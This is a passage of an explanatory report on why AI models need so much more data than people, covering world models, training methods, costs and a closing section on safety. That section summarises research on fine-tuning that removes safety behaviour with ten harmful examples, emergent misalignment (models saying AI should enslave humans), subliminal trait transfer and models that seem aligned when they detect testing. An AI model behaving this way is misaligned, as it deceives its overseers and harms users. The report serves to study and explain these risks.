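EfficientZero V2 (2024) also plans before it acts. It samples several possible actions, predicts the consequences of each, drops the less promising ones and looks further ahead with the rest. It also re-analyses old experiences with its latest world model, since a better model can learn more from the same event. On a test of 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps (about two hours of play) per game, it had a mean normalised score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, where 0 is random play and 1 is the human baseline.

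The average hides very uneven results.

| Atari game | EfficientZero V2 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. On nine others, people beat every deep reinforcement learning program in the comparison. The program does best in fast games that reward good moves immediately, and worst in games where a player has to explore a maze or wait a long time for a reward. People can guess the goal of a detective game like *Private Eye*, but the program has to discover it by accident, and imagination can't help much with a reward the program has never encountered.

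These results are the best evidence that a known method can greatly reduce the need for real experience, but they come from small, self-contained worlds. Errors also build up when a world model simulates a long sequence. A model that predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time will get a 100-step sequence entirely right only about 37 percent of the time. Developers have built narrow world models, mostly simulations of users or patients for practising conversations, but nobody has shown one general enough for everything a language model does.

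Language models pick up some implicit knowledge of how the world works, but a training program can't easily isolate that knowledge and use it to simulate practice. Simulation has little use for programming tasks, because running the real program usually takes fewer resources than predicting the result and is always more accurate. It would help more where real trials are slow or expensive, as in laboratory experiments.

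Another commenter on the essay points out that only some world models have temporal abstraction, the ability to plan in large steps. The commenter has seen few programs that use it to learn from less data. Someone planning a trip, for example, thinks of taking a train, not of each footstep on the way to the station. Planning in fewer steps would also leave fewer chances for errors to build up.

Self-driving cars are a difficult case for the view that AI models learn less efficiently than humans because they lack world models. Waymo trains its driving software on billions of miles generated by a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, and Tesla trains its software in a simulation learned from customers' videos. Both companies still use far more driving data than a teenager does. The essay attributes this to the small computers in the cars, which is plausible but untested.

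### Very large networks trained at high learning rates

Gwern's own proposal, which he calls catapulting, changes how a network is trained but keeps most of its design. He thinks today's models learn too greedily. Gradient descent takes them to the nearest set of parameters that predicts the training text well, and this solution is often a mix of memorised facts and shortcuts. A simpler, more general solution may exist, but with parameters too different for gradient descent's small steps to reach.

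His main evidence is grokking, which researchers first saw in small networks learning arithmetic. Such a network quickly memorises its training problems but gets nearly every new one wrong. If training continues long after that, the network sometimes starts to solve new problems too, because it has replaced its memorised answers with a method for calculating them. Weight decay, which discourages memorising, makes this more likely.

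To get the same effect in a language model, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes the following:

1. Build a network with perhaps 100 trillion parameters, about as many as the brain has synapses.
2. Train it on only about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied and free of repetition as possible.
3. Repeatedly raise the learning rate, to throw the network out of its current solution, and lower it again so that the network can settle into a better one.
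4. Continue for many cycles, even while the results look bad.

Gwern thinks this could explain why people forget most of their early childhood, are poor at memorising text and develop in bursts. He would expect all three from a learner that keeps giving up old solutions for more general ones. These parallels are suggestive, but a theory built to fit known facts needs new predictions to test it, and Gwern rates the idea "unlikely".

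Some recent results are consistent with parts of Gwern's proposal. q0, which holds the record for data efficiency in Slowrun, also depends on cycles of high and low learning rates. But much of its benefit comes from averaging many saved copies of the model, whereas Gwern expects a single network to reach a fundamentally better solution. Kim and colleagues also found that the benefit of size levelled off early, although they didn't use cycles of high learning rates. Gwern knows of almost no research on such cycles in large language models.

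A full test would be expensive but not impossible. By the usual formula of 6 × N × D, one pass over 133 million tokens (100 million words) with 100 trillion parameters takes

6 × 10^14 × 1.33 × 10^8 = 8 × 10^22 operations,

so about 1,250 passes would take the 10^26 operations that McCandlish gave as an upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. At two bytes each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of some 1,400 Nvidia H200 chips, and training would need several times as many. Time could be a bigger problem, because extra chips can't speed up a long series of small steps much.

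Gwern therefore suggests starting with arithmetic. A researcher would train some small models in the usual way and others in the new way, test them only on the hardest 0.1 percent of problems, and compare how fast their errors fall as training grows. If the catapulted models' errors fell faster, those models would eventually overtake the others even if they started out worse. The researcher would have to fix the length of training in advance, because a believer in the method could always explain a failure by saying that training stopped too soon.

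The founders suspect that data-efficient models may be larger than today's and expect them to remember fewer facts. Both expectations are consistent with catapulting, but many other methods would have the same effects, and the founders have not said that they are trying anything like it.

### Whether the missing method is already known

Byrnes expects researchers to find a much better learning method than today's, probably a new form of reinforcement learning with a world model. His argument about learning to drive implies that AI models lack something other than data. He also doesn't think a brain is just a huge language model. Brains keep learning throughout life and plan with models of the world. He thinks they also never learn by pure imitation, as a language model does in pretraining, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like a language model's layers.

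Byrnes also guesses that, with this method, "one consumer gaming GPU" could train a system with human-level intelligence from scratch and run it at human speed. He bases this mainly on his estimate of how much computing the brain does, and only partly on how little data people need. Someone could therefore accept that the brain learns very efficiently and still reject his guess about the GPU.

The LessWrong essay argues that known methods (world models, replay, reward functions, synthetic data and larger networks) would together account for most of the gap, but that nearly all of them reduce the need for data by using more computing. On this view, training a human-level system would take at least 1,000 times more computing than the best consumer chip can supply. The essay gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from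 about two years of varied driving. The model would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer. Two years of driving around the clock is about 17,500 hours, roughly a fifth of a 16-year-old's waking hours since birth.

Although their conclusions differ, both expect world models to play a central part. In replying to Byrnes, the author conceded that a few ideas are still missing, especially about how to train a world model that keeps learning and applies its knowledge to new tasks. The components of a solution can be known long before anyone knows how to combine them. One commenter said the problem is solved only in the sense that transformers, the design behind today's language models, were "a solved problem 20 years before the paper came out".

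The essay has the better evidence on computing requirements. Dreamer and EfficientZero use extra computing to replace real experience with simulated practice, and q0 uses it to make hundreds of passes over its text. A few methods, including Muon, have saved both data and computing, but their gains are modest. Byrnes's objection about whether the known parts are sufficient still stands, because nobody has combined them into a system that learns as broadly as a child. He has not published a design for his alternative, so neither side has a working example yet.

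Gwern also argues from biology that humans are unlikely to have a unique learning method. Human brains look like scaled-up primate brains, no known mutation introduced a new way of learning, and some birds are remarkably intelligent with much smaller brains. This doesn't rule out an excellent learning method that people share with ravens and chimpanzees, which would be just as useful to the lab.

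### Other labs with the same aim

Several other start-ups are pursuing new learning methods, and some have been more specific than Flapping Airplanes. Core Automation wants its models to learn continuously from experience and to need 100 times less data. In January its founder, Jerry Tworek, was seeking to raise between $500 million and $1 billion. He told reporters that he had left OpenAI because fundamental research of this kind was no longer a priority there, according to The Decoder.

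Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to work on world models, the approach with the strongest results in games. Stanciuc classes AMI Labs, Flapping Airplanes and Mirendil as "neolabs", start-ups that put research before products. Mirendil raised $200 million in June.

Tworek's target, a hundredfold saving in training data, is the easiest to check. Someone could train a model on a fixed amount of text and compare it with a standard model trained on 100 times as much. The target is about eight times the 12.9-fold saving that Mandal and colleagues measured for q0. Flapping Airplanes has not set a comparable target for its own models.

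## What better data efficiency would change in the economy and in AI capabilities

The lab's fifth premise is that closing the gap would matter greatly. The founders argued for it on launch day in an interview for TBPN's *Netflix & AI Slop, Saudi Liquidity Crunch, Clawdbot Reactions* (2026). Asher Spector blamed models' poor data efficiency for whatever trouble businesses have had using AI for anything besides chat, search and coding. He reasoned that a model a million times more data-efficient would be a million times easier to put into the economy. His examples were robotics, scientific discovery and trading, and he called trading "the most valuable next token prediction problem in the world".

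Smith said better data efficiency would also help companies with little data of their own. Many of them now hire specialists to train a model on their records, and he said both sides end up unhappy. The specialists keep asking for more data after the clients have handed over all they have, and the clients are disappointed with the results.

Spector described a choice between variable and fixed costs. A developer can keep collecting custom data for every new task, or invest once in a method that makes each new task cheaper. He still expects some tasks to need custom data.

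### How far costs would fall

Ease of use would not rise in proportion to data efficiency, because data is only part of the cost of putting a model to work. The table splits the first-year cost of using a model for one task into five parts. All the amounts are illustrative, but the data cost is based on real pay. Sacra reports that experts working through the data supplier Mercor earn more than $85 an hour on average and receive 60 to 70 percent of what customers pay. If 200 experts work 40 hours each at $85 an hour, they earn $680,000, so the customer pays about $1 million.

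| Cost | Today | Data cost divided by 1,000 | Also twice the running cost | Also ten times the training cost, with running cost unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Training | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Running the model | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Checking its work | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
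| Integration with other software | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,301,000 | $2,801,000 |

Dividing the data cost by 1,000 only halves the total. In general, if data makes up a share s of the total and becomes k times cheaper, the total falls by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

The saving can't exceed 1/(1 − s), however large k becomes. This limit is a factor of 2 if data makes up half the cost and 10 if it makes up 90 percent. For a millionfold saving, everything except data would have to cost less than a millionth of the total.

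Data makes up a larger share of the total cost where experts are expensive. Recruiters advertised $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, the same 8,000 hours would cost the customer $4.8 million, and a thousandfold data saving would cut the total by a factor of 5.8. The last column of the table shows how a method that saves data by using much more computing, as q0 does, could make the whole project more expensive.

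The founders point out that some data isn't available at any price, which is a better argument than proportional savings. Suppose a factory has 200 records of a rare fault, but a model needs 100,000 to learn to predict it. The factory can't buy the rest. If a better method lowered the requirement to 100, the project would go from impossible to fairly cheap. Lower costs can also make a project worth doing. In the table's example, a company that expects to gain $1.5 million from the model would reject the project today but accept it after the data saving.

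Better data efficiency would help more in some of the founders' examples than in others. A chemist who can afford 50 experiments would gain a lot from a model that learns from 50, but any resulting drug would still have to go through clinical trials. In trading, chance limits what anyone can learn. Suppose a strategy's average yearly profit is half its standard deviation, a measure of how much the profit varies from year to year. By the usual standard of two standard errors, it takes (2/0.5)² = 16 years of results to show that the profit is not luck. A better learning method can't make that record more conclusive, though a strategy that makes many independent bets produces evidence faster.

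### Common skills and rare ones

Patel agrees with the lab about the size of the gap, but in *The data black hole at the center of AI* he gives a good reason to think it matters less than it seems. He imagines a person who must read every public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, before becoming a competent developer. Training that person would make no sense, because afterwards they could work on only one project at a time. A model can do that reading once and use what it learned in billions of sessions.

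In the worked example, $1 million of data adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each use if people use the skill a billion times, and $1,000 if they use it a thousand times. Making the data 1,000 times cheaper would save users of the common skill almost nothing, but it would cut the rare skill's data cost to $1 per use.

Developers seem to concentrate on some kinds of work and leave out others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 public AI benchmarks to the tasks that make up American jobs. Only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five benchmark questions. That includes 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. The map counts tests that models have not yet mastered, not training data, so it is only indirect evidence of what developers train for.

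Spreading the cost over many users also works badly when conditions change. A model that learns a country's tax rules from $1 million of expert examples may need new examples after each reform, so its developer may have to pay again before enough people have used the skill to cover the first $1 million. Existing models can read the new rules in a prompt. That is often enough for a simple change, but may not be enough for one that affects how accountants judge hundreds of unusual cases.

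Another problem is that a company's private records and habits are useful mainly to that company. When it trains a model, an insurer that settles claims in its own way can't split the cost with its competitors, and it may not want to show them its records. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argues that companies can already adapt freely available models with a fraction of the resources leading developers need (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). His company sells the data and testing they would use, so he has an interest in saying this, but his claim is plausible for companies with plenty of records. Adapting a free model would do little for the clients Smith described, who have already run out of data.

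It is unclear how much work is rare, changeable or private, and Patel says the share varies by job. Bank tellers and travel agents did predictable work that companies automated long before modern AI, while software engineers deal every day with problems very different from anything in a model's training data. He would bet demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026, largely because AI makes them more productive.

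### What developers pay for expert data

AI developers' spending on expert data is a rough measure of what the inefficiency costs them. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which is based on reporting by The Information. About 91 percent of that came from companies that build AI models. By June, Mercor's annualized revenue was $2 billion. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, put the equivalent figure for its competitor Handshake at nearly $1 billion.

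The two companies' customers therefore spend about $3 billion a year. Spending on other suppliers, such as Surge and Scale AI, would add to that, and Patel expects the industry to reach tens of billions soon. Even so, eliminating the need for all this data would save less than you would expect from the founders' talk of a millionfold improvement, so most of the economic value of better data efficiency would have to come from tasks that nobody can teach a model today.

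Mercor expects that kind of demand to grow. It told investors that by 2028, start-ups and large companies outside AI would bring in more of its revenue than model developers. A data-efficient model would reduce what each of those customers needs to buy, though cheaper training might bring in many more customers. Ben Spector is connected to both sides of this market because Prod, the incubator he founded, also helped form Mercor, according to GV.

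### Larger models and scarce chips

Asher Spector, one of the founders, told TBPN he wasn't sure that data-efficient models would cost less to run than today's models. He suspects they may be larger.

This is a serious limitation given his view of the chip market. In October he predicted that demand for AI would outpace the supply of both chips and data, and the evidence on chips supports him. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that Amazon had nearly sold out access to its Trainium2 chips by April, and that the three big makers of memory chips had already sold most of their 2026 supply. It adds that demand for the fast memory AI models use is likely to exceed supply for at least three more years.

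If chips stay scarce, a method that uses more computing to reduce the need for data would ease the data shortage but worsen the chip shortage. It would still be useful where data is harder to get than computing, as in robotics, but a company with plenty of data might prefer an ordinary model. The lab therefore has a practical reason to work on chip software alongside its research. Stanciuc reports that the lab eventually plans to sell technology that makes AI cheaper for other companies, which depends at least as much on running costs as on data.

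### When training text may run short

Cahn justified Sequoia's investment partly by saying, in January, that there is only one internet and "we've run out of it". He gave no figures. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

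The largest corpus whose size is public, the 40 trillion tokens behind Llama 4 Scout, is less than a seventh of the central estimate. Kim and colleagues' growth rates suggest how quickly the rest might go. Developers quadruple their pretraining compute each year, and a compute-optimal developer divides each increase equally between parameters and tokens, so the amount of text doubles. Starting from 40 trillion tokens in 2025, that gives

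40 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 320 trillion tokens in 2028.

New web text, growing at about 3 percent a year, would delay the shortage only by weeks or months. But the shortage could come later than estimated, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing than outsiders had assumed, and because developers can repeat text or generate more. It could come earlier for the best text, since developers discard much of what they collect. Cahn's statement was therefore premature for text in general, though he may be right about the highest-quality text.

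A shortage would make data efficiency more valuable, but the Chinchilla law suggests that the benefit would be modest where text is already plentiful. For the Chinchilla model, limited data accounts for 0.0752 of a total loss of 1.9739. If a new method made each token as useful as a thousand, that 0.0752 would shrink by a factor of 1,000^0.3658, or about 12.5, and the total loss would fall by 0.069. If the same model had been trained on only 30 billion tokens, the loss would have fallen by 0.282, about four times as much. A small drop in loss can greatly improve ability, and a new method might not follow this law. Still, the calculation supports the founders' focus on fields with little data.

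### Whether models can think deeper by reading less

The founders hope for better models as well as cheaper ones. Cyris Kissane, a member of the lab's team, described the goal as "models that think deeper by reading less", according to IQ.wiki. The phrase could mean that a model will reach today's level of reasoning with less text, or that reading less would itself improve a model's reasoning, perhaps because a model that can't rely on memorised answers has to find general rules.

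With current methods, models trained on less text reason less well. The BabyLM models learned common grammar from 100 million words but little everyday knowledge, and they couldn't learn new tasks from a prompt. Grokking shows that a network that has memorised its training data can still find a better solution, but it does so by training much longer, not by training on less data. Asher Spector called human-level intelligence "merely the floor on what is possible". His hopes don't depend on using less data, since he said the lab might eventually train on the whole internet.

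Models trained on enormous amounts of data have learned to think deeply about some subjects. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Several models also reached or came close to the top score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests them on unfamiliar games. These results are strong evidence that data-hungry models can do more than recombine what they have read.

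These results also weaken GV's prediction that the next leap in AI would come from a completely different approach rather than a larger computing cluster. The leap came from models that still learn from vast amounts of data. GV may have been partly right about clusters, because Kaplan attributes most of Anthropic's recent progress to better algorithms, but those improvements didn't require abandoning the current approach. A developer could reasonably conclude that building on what these models do well is wiser than spending years trying to make them learn like people.

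However, mathematics is an unusually favourable subject because a computer can check a formal proof and practice takes few resources. The success is weaker evidence about work such as negotiating a contract or managing a team, which a model can't practise this way.

According to Patel, leading AI companies plan to handle such work by automating AI research first, then having the automated researchers solve the problem of data efficiency. A program can test a new learning method by training a small model and measuring its loss, as Slowrun does, so even models that learn inefficiently would get the quick, reliable feedback they need for this research. If the plan worked, it would support Flapping Airplanes' belief that a better method exists and matters, but the lab would lose much of the advantage of having looked for it first.

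### Robots

Physical work remains the clearest example of an ability where AI lags. By June 2026, millions of hours of demonstrations had not produced robots that could handle complex, open-ended tasks. Patel blames inefficient learning for the absence of a robotics industry worth tens of trillions of dollars.

The best support for his diagnosis is that people can learn to do useful work with the same robots by remote control. If a person can clear a table with a particular robot arm, its motors and cameras are good enough for that task, and the missing part is a program that can control them. This doesn't justify his estimate of the industry's size, because a robot that can do a job may still be too slow or cost more than the worker it would replace.

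Data for robots is also harder to get than text. Fortune's *AI models are choking on junk data* (2026) reports that models of the physical world need far more data because the world is so complex, and engineers often have to simulate it through many hours of virtual re-enactments. Suppliers find poor-quality data easier to produce, and much of it doesn't improve the models.

Collecting a million hours of demonstrations takes 500 people a year if each works 2,000 hours. If a robot needed only a thousandth as many hours, one person could provide the demonstrations in six months, and a factory could teach its robots a new job without waiting for an AI company to do it. This would be a much bigger change than halving the cost of an office task that models can already do.

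The factory would still have to test whether the robot was safe and reliable. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts in a row without a failure, no matter how few demonstrations the robot learned from.

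## What better data efficiency would change for safety

Flapping Airplanes does not appear to have taken a public position on safety, and the arguments about what its success would mean for safety come from other people. At the launch its founders talked about data, computing, customers and hiring, according to TBPN Digest, and the October plans that Stanciuc reports are about chips and cheaper AI. IQ.wiki's account of the lab's website doesn't mention safety either. Among the investors, GV comes closest to the subject when it says today's models lack the "robustness of true human intelligence", but it is talking about quality. A young lab with nothing to sell may not have needed a safety policy yet, and its silence doesn't show that the founders have ignored safety.

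### Limits on computing

Governments that want to oversee the most capable AI often start with computing power because it is the easiest input to monitor. Text and ideas spread easily, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The European Union's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and imposes extra duties on the developer.

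Training takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations by the usual formula, which counts a token again each time the model reads it. For each token, the model uses roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and backpropagation uses about four more operations to work out how to change that parameter.

| Training run | Parameters | Different tokens | Passes | Operations |
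|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 1 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Little data, read once | 1 trillion | 100 million | 1 | 6 × 10^20 |
| Little data, read repeatedly | 1 trillion | 100 million | 100,000 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Brain-sized model, little data, read once | 150 trillion | 100 million | 1 | 9 × 10^22 |

A trillion-parameter model that learned everything from one reading of 100 million tokens would use about 17,000 times less computing than the European threshold. If it needed 100,000 readings, it would use as much computing as the ordinary model. Using less data therefore reduces computing only if the method cuts the data by a larger factor than it raises the computing per token. q0, the Slowrun record holder, cut the data by a factor of 12.9 but made 960 passes, so it did not reduce computing.

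Byrnes expects a method that would use far less computing than the threshold. He guesses that human-level AI could train on one consumer gaming chip. A chip that sustained 10^14 operations a second would perform about 3 × 10^21 in a year, roughly 1/3,000 of the threshold. If he is right, limits on computing would do little to stop anyone who knew the method, and no regulator could keep track of every gaming computer.

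The LessWrong essay concludes the opposite, that limits on computing are unlikely to become irrelevant, because it estimates that training a human-level system would take at least 1,000 times more computing power than the best consumer chip provides. One commenter adds that such a chip probably couldn't hold enough parameters and might need years or decades to train a system with an adult's abilities.

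The essay has better evidence for now, but a factor of 1,000 is a small margin. A thousand chips running for a year would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, still below the European threshold. At a few thousand dollars each, the chips would cost a few million dollars, which would deter a hobbyist but not a company or a well-funded criminal group. The essay's figure is a minimum, so the true requirement could be much higher.

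Its author is also much less confident about running a model than about training one. A trained model can be far smaller than the system that produced it, so a human-level model might run on a consumer chip even if training it took a data centre. He doubts it could improve itself much further on that chip, because continued learning takes so much computing. Even so, limits on training would come too late once someone had stolen or published the parameters.

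Regulators already face a milder version of this problem. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, it would fall a thousandfold in just under four years. A breakthrough in learning might cause the same drop in months, leaving lawmakers little time to replace a fixed threshold with something better, such as tests of what a model can do.

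### Filtering dangerous text out of training

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous things. This matters most for open models, because anyone can download their parameters and retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text that could help someone make biological weapons. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a small classifier model to select which of those to drop. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the total training computation. These models scored much lower than models trained on unfiltered text on tests of the dangerous subjects, and about the same on unrelated tests.

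The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026) found an even larger effect in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-level Data Filtering*, which removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 as much compute, and filtering worked better as models grew.

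These safeguards work because current models need many examples to learn a subject. If the amount of text needed fell in proportion to data efficiency, a 1,000-fold improvement would reduce O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens to 300,000, or two or three books. A 100,000-fold improvement would reduce them to 3,000, or a few pages. The reduction would probably be smaller for facts, since no learner can work out an arbitrary list of ingredients from less text than it takes to write the list down. It could be this large for skills, such as working out why an experiment failed.

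Filtering mistakes would also matter more. Suppose a corpus contains 1 billion tokens on a dangerous subject and the filter catches 99 percent of them. An ordinary model may learn little from the 10 million that remain. A model that is 1,000 times more data-efficient could learn as much from them as an ordinary model would from 10 billion, ten times the number of dangerous tokens in the corpus before filtering.

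*Deep Ignorance* already includes a hint of this. Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt. The filtering didn't prevent them from learning it in context, which is the most data-efficient kind of learning that current models do.

A small corpus also has the advantage that people can read all of it. A hundred million tokens are about 75 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person could read them in 5,000 hours, and ten people could do it in about three months of full-time work. Ten trillion tokens would take one person 250,000 years of full-time work. A developer with a small corpus could have people judge every page instead of relying on a classifier.

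However, the lab may still choose to train on the whole internet, and a model that generates its own practice material to make up for scarce text would produce far more than anyone could read. Reading the text may also not reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on those lists, a fresh copy of the original model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent, though a reader would have seen only numbers. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different originals, so it gives reason to distrust text from related models, but not text that people wrote.

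### Models that keep learning after release

Developers test a model and then run the same parameters for every user, so the tests are evidence of how the deployed model will behave, as long as people use it in roughly the ways the testers tried. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher who works on data-efficient pretraining describes current models as "literally frozen in deployment" and able to learn only superficially.

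Testing gets much harder if a model's parameters keep changing. Suppose 10,000 customers each get a copy of one model, and each copy learns from its customer's work. After a month there are 10,000 different models, and the testers have examined none of them. If the copies learn slowly, the developer can test a few every month and assume the rest have not changed much, but if a copy can pick up a new skill in an afternoon, last week's test may be out of date. The developer would also have to restart any long run of trials without a failure, like the 30,000 needed for a robot, after every important change.

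When a current model keeps its lessons in written notes, a user can read them and delete a bad one, but if a model stores its lessons by changing billions of parameters, nobody can reliably find a single lesson among them.

A model that learns from less data is also easier to corrupt. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, within a day because users got it to post offensive messages. Many had told it to repeat them, so Tay is only partly an example of learning. But an assistant that learned from a handful of examples could pick up a lasting habit from one dishonest user or a malicious web page. The developer could guard against this by keeping an earlier copy to restore and testing every update before it reached customers, but waiting for tests would give up some of the speed that makes such a model attractive.

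This concern applies more directly to Core Automation, which wants its models to learn continuously, than to Flapping Airplanes. Core Automation's long-term plans include "self-replicating factories", according to The Decoder. Flapping Airplanes has not said whether its models would keep learning once customers have them. IQ.wiki quotes one of its slogans as "let's give the models a childhood". That would fit a model that learns quickly during training and then stays fixed, which testers could examine much as they do now. Better data efficiency makes it practical for a model to learn from a single customer, but a developer can still choose not to allow it.

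The design of the learner also matters. The LessWrong essay argues that a system that plans and learns inside a world model has meaningfully different safety properties from other systems, and that safety researchers should study such systems before companies use them widely. It suggests that a world model might be safer if developers kept it separate from the part that chooses actions and trained it only to predict, never to earn rewards. Developers could then check whether its predictions were honest separately from whether the system was pursuing the right goals.

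Tests of fixed models may already be getting less informative. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers can no longer observe how they act when they believe nobody is watching. It predicts that models will seem aligned with their developers' intentions even when they are not. Better data efficiency could make this worse, because a fast learner might need only a few examples to tell a test from real use.

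### Teaching values with a few examples

Developers can't write an example for every situation an AI system will face, so they need it to generalise correctly from the examples they have. A more data-efficient system might do this well. Pretrained models already change a great deal when trained on small datasets, and the results are both encouraging and worrying.

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) retrained versions of GPT-3 on just 80 short texts. Each text answered a question on a sensitive subject in line with values the researchers had chosen. Human raters judged the retrained models' answers closer to those values, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

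It takes even less to undo good behaviour. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. They report this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*

These two experiments taught models roughly the behaviour that the examples showed. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a stranger result, in which training also changed behaviour that the examples didn't show. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model did not give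 such answers.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model didn't become broadly misaligned. The first model had apparently learned something about the kind of character who would secretly give people bad code, as well as how to write it. Training the first model on only 500 examples had much less effect than training it on all 6,000.

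Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI later found part of the mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to morally bad characters in the pretraining text, and showed that it controls much of the effect. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples made the model behave well again.

A few hundred training examples can repair a model, and ten can ruin one. A more data-efficient model would need even fewer for either. That would favour developers as long as they controlled the training data, but it would favour attackers once the model's parameters were public.

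Learning from fewer examples also leaves more room for misunderstanding. If an assistant tells the truth in 100 examples and the user is pleased each time, the examples fit both "be honest" and "please the user". A million varied examples would probably include some honest answers that the user disliked. A learner that settles on a rule after 100 examples has to use its prior to choose between the two rules, so its values would depend heavily on assumptions that don't appear in its training text.

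People may manage this partly because they share innate social drives. Reward functions would be the artificial counterpart of those drives, and the essay calls their design a promising area for safety research. It is also unclear whether the experiments on small datasets apply to the models that Flapping Airplanes wants. GPT-4o had been trained on an enormous number of stories about villains before it was trained on flawed code, and a dataset of 100 million words would contain far fewer.

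### Whether slow learning limits the danger

Some people find the gap in data efficiency reassuring. One commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's essay argues that predictions of AI takeover assume the learning process itself will improve, and that takeover won't happen if companies only do more of the same learning. A commenter on the LessWrong essay expects that without a breakthrough in learning, AI will stay slow at acquiring deep skills and so won't lead quickly to superintelligence. Others think AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most jobs, so very general superintelligence would require a long, expensive period of real-world use. That would give society some time to notice problems and respond.

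If they are right, poor data efficiency slows AI development, and Flapping Airplanes is trying to remove that limit. This would matter even if the lab built nothing dangerous itself, because it plans to sell its technology to other companies.

The OpenAI researcher once drew some comfort from the same weaknesses but no longer does. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* acknowledges that current models are far worse than people at turning experience into competence, but argues that their ability to "steer the world" is growing rapidly anyway. The LessWrong essay likewise argues that AI could automate jobs rapidly even if it remained 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely. It doesn't consider the gap a lasting barrier to dangerous capabilities. What a model can do to a computer network depends on how well it understands networks, not on how much text it needed to learn about them.

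This argument is the stronger one where data is plentiful, as in programming. The gap offers more protection where a dangerous plan requires learning from rare or unrepeatable events, such as a particular government's reactions in a crisis. The essay adds that uneven progress could help safety somewhat, for instance if superhuman AI programmers arrive well before AI agents with lasting memories of their own experience.

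Patel worries most about AI combining human-like learning with the advantages software already has. AI systems can work much faster than people, train on vastly more data and coordinate much better. He writes that models that could also learn as efficiently as people would be "far scarier and wilder". If 10,000 copies of such a model each learned from a day's work and could pool what they had learned, the model would gain more than 27 years of experience every day. Pooling and learning quickly are separate problems, and a developer might solve only one. But people can't copy a skill from one brain to another, so a model that matched human data efficiency and could also pool what its copies learned would soon learn far more than any person.
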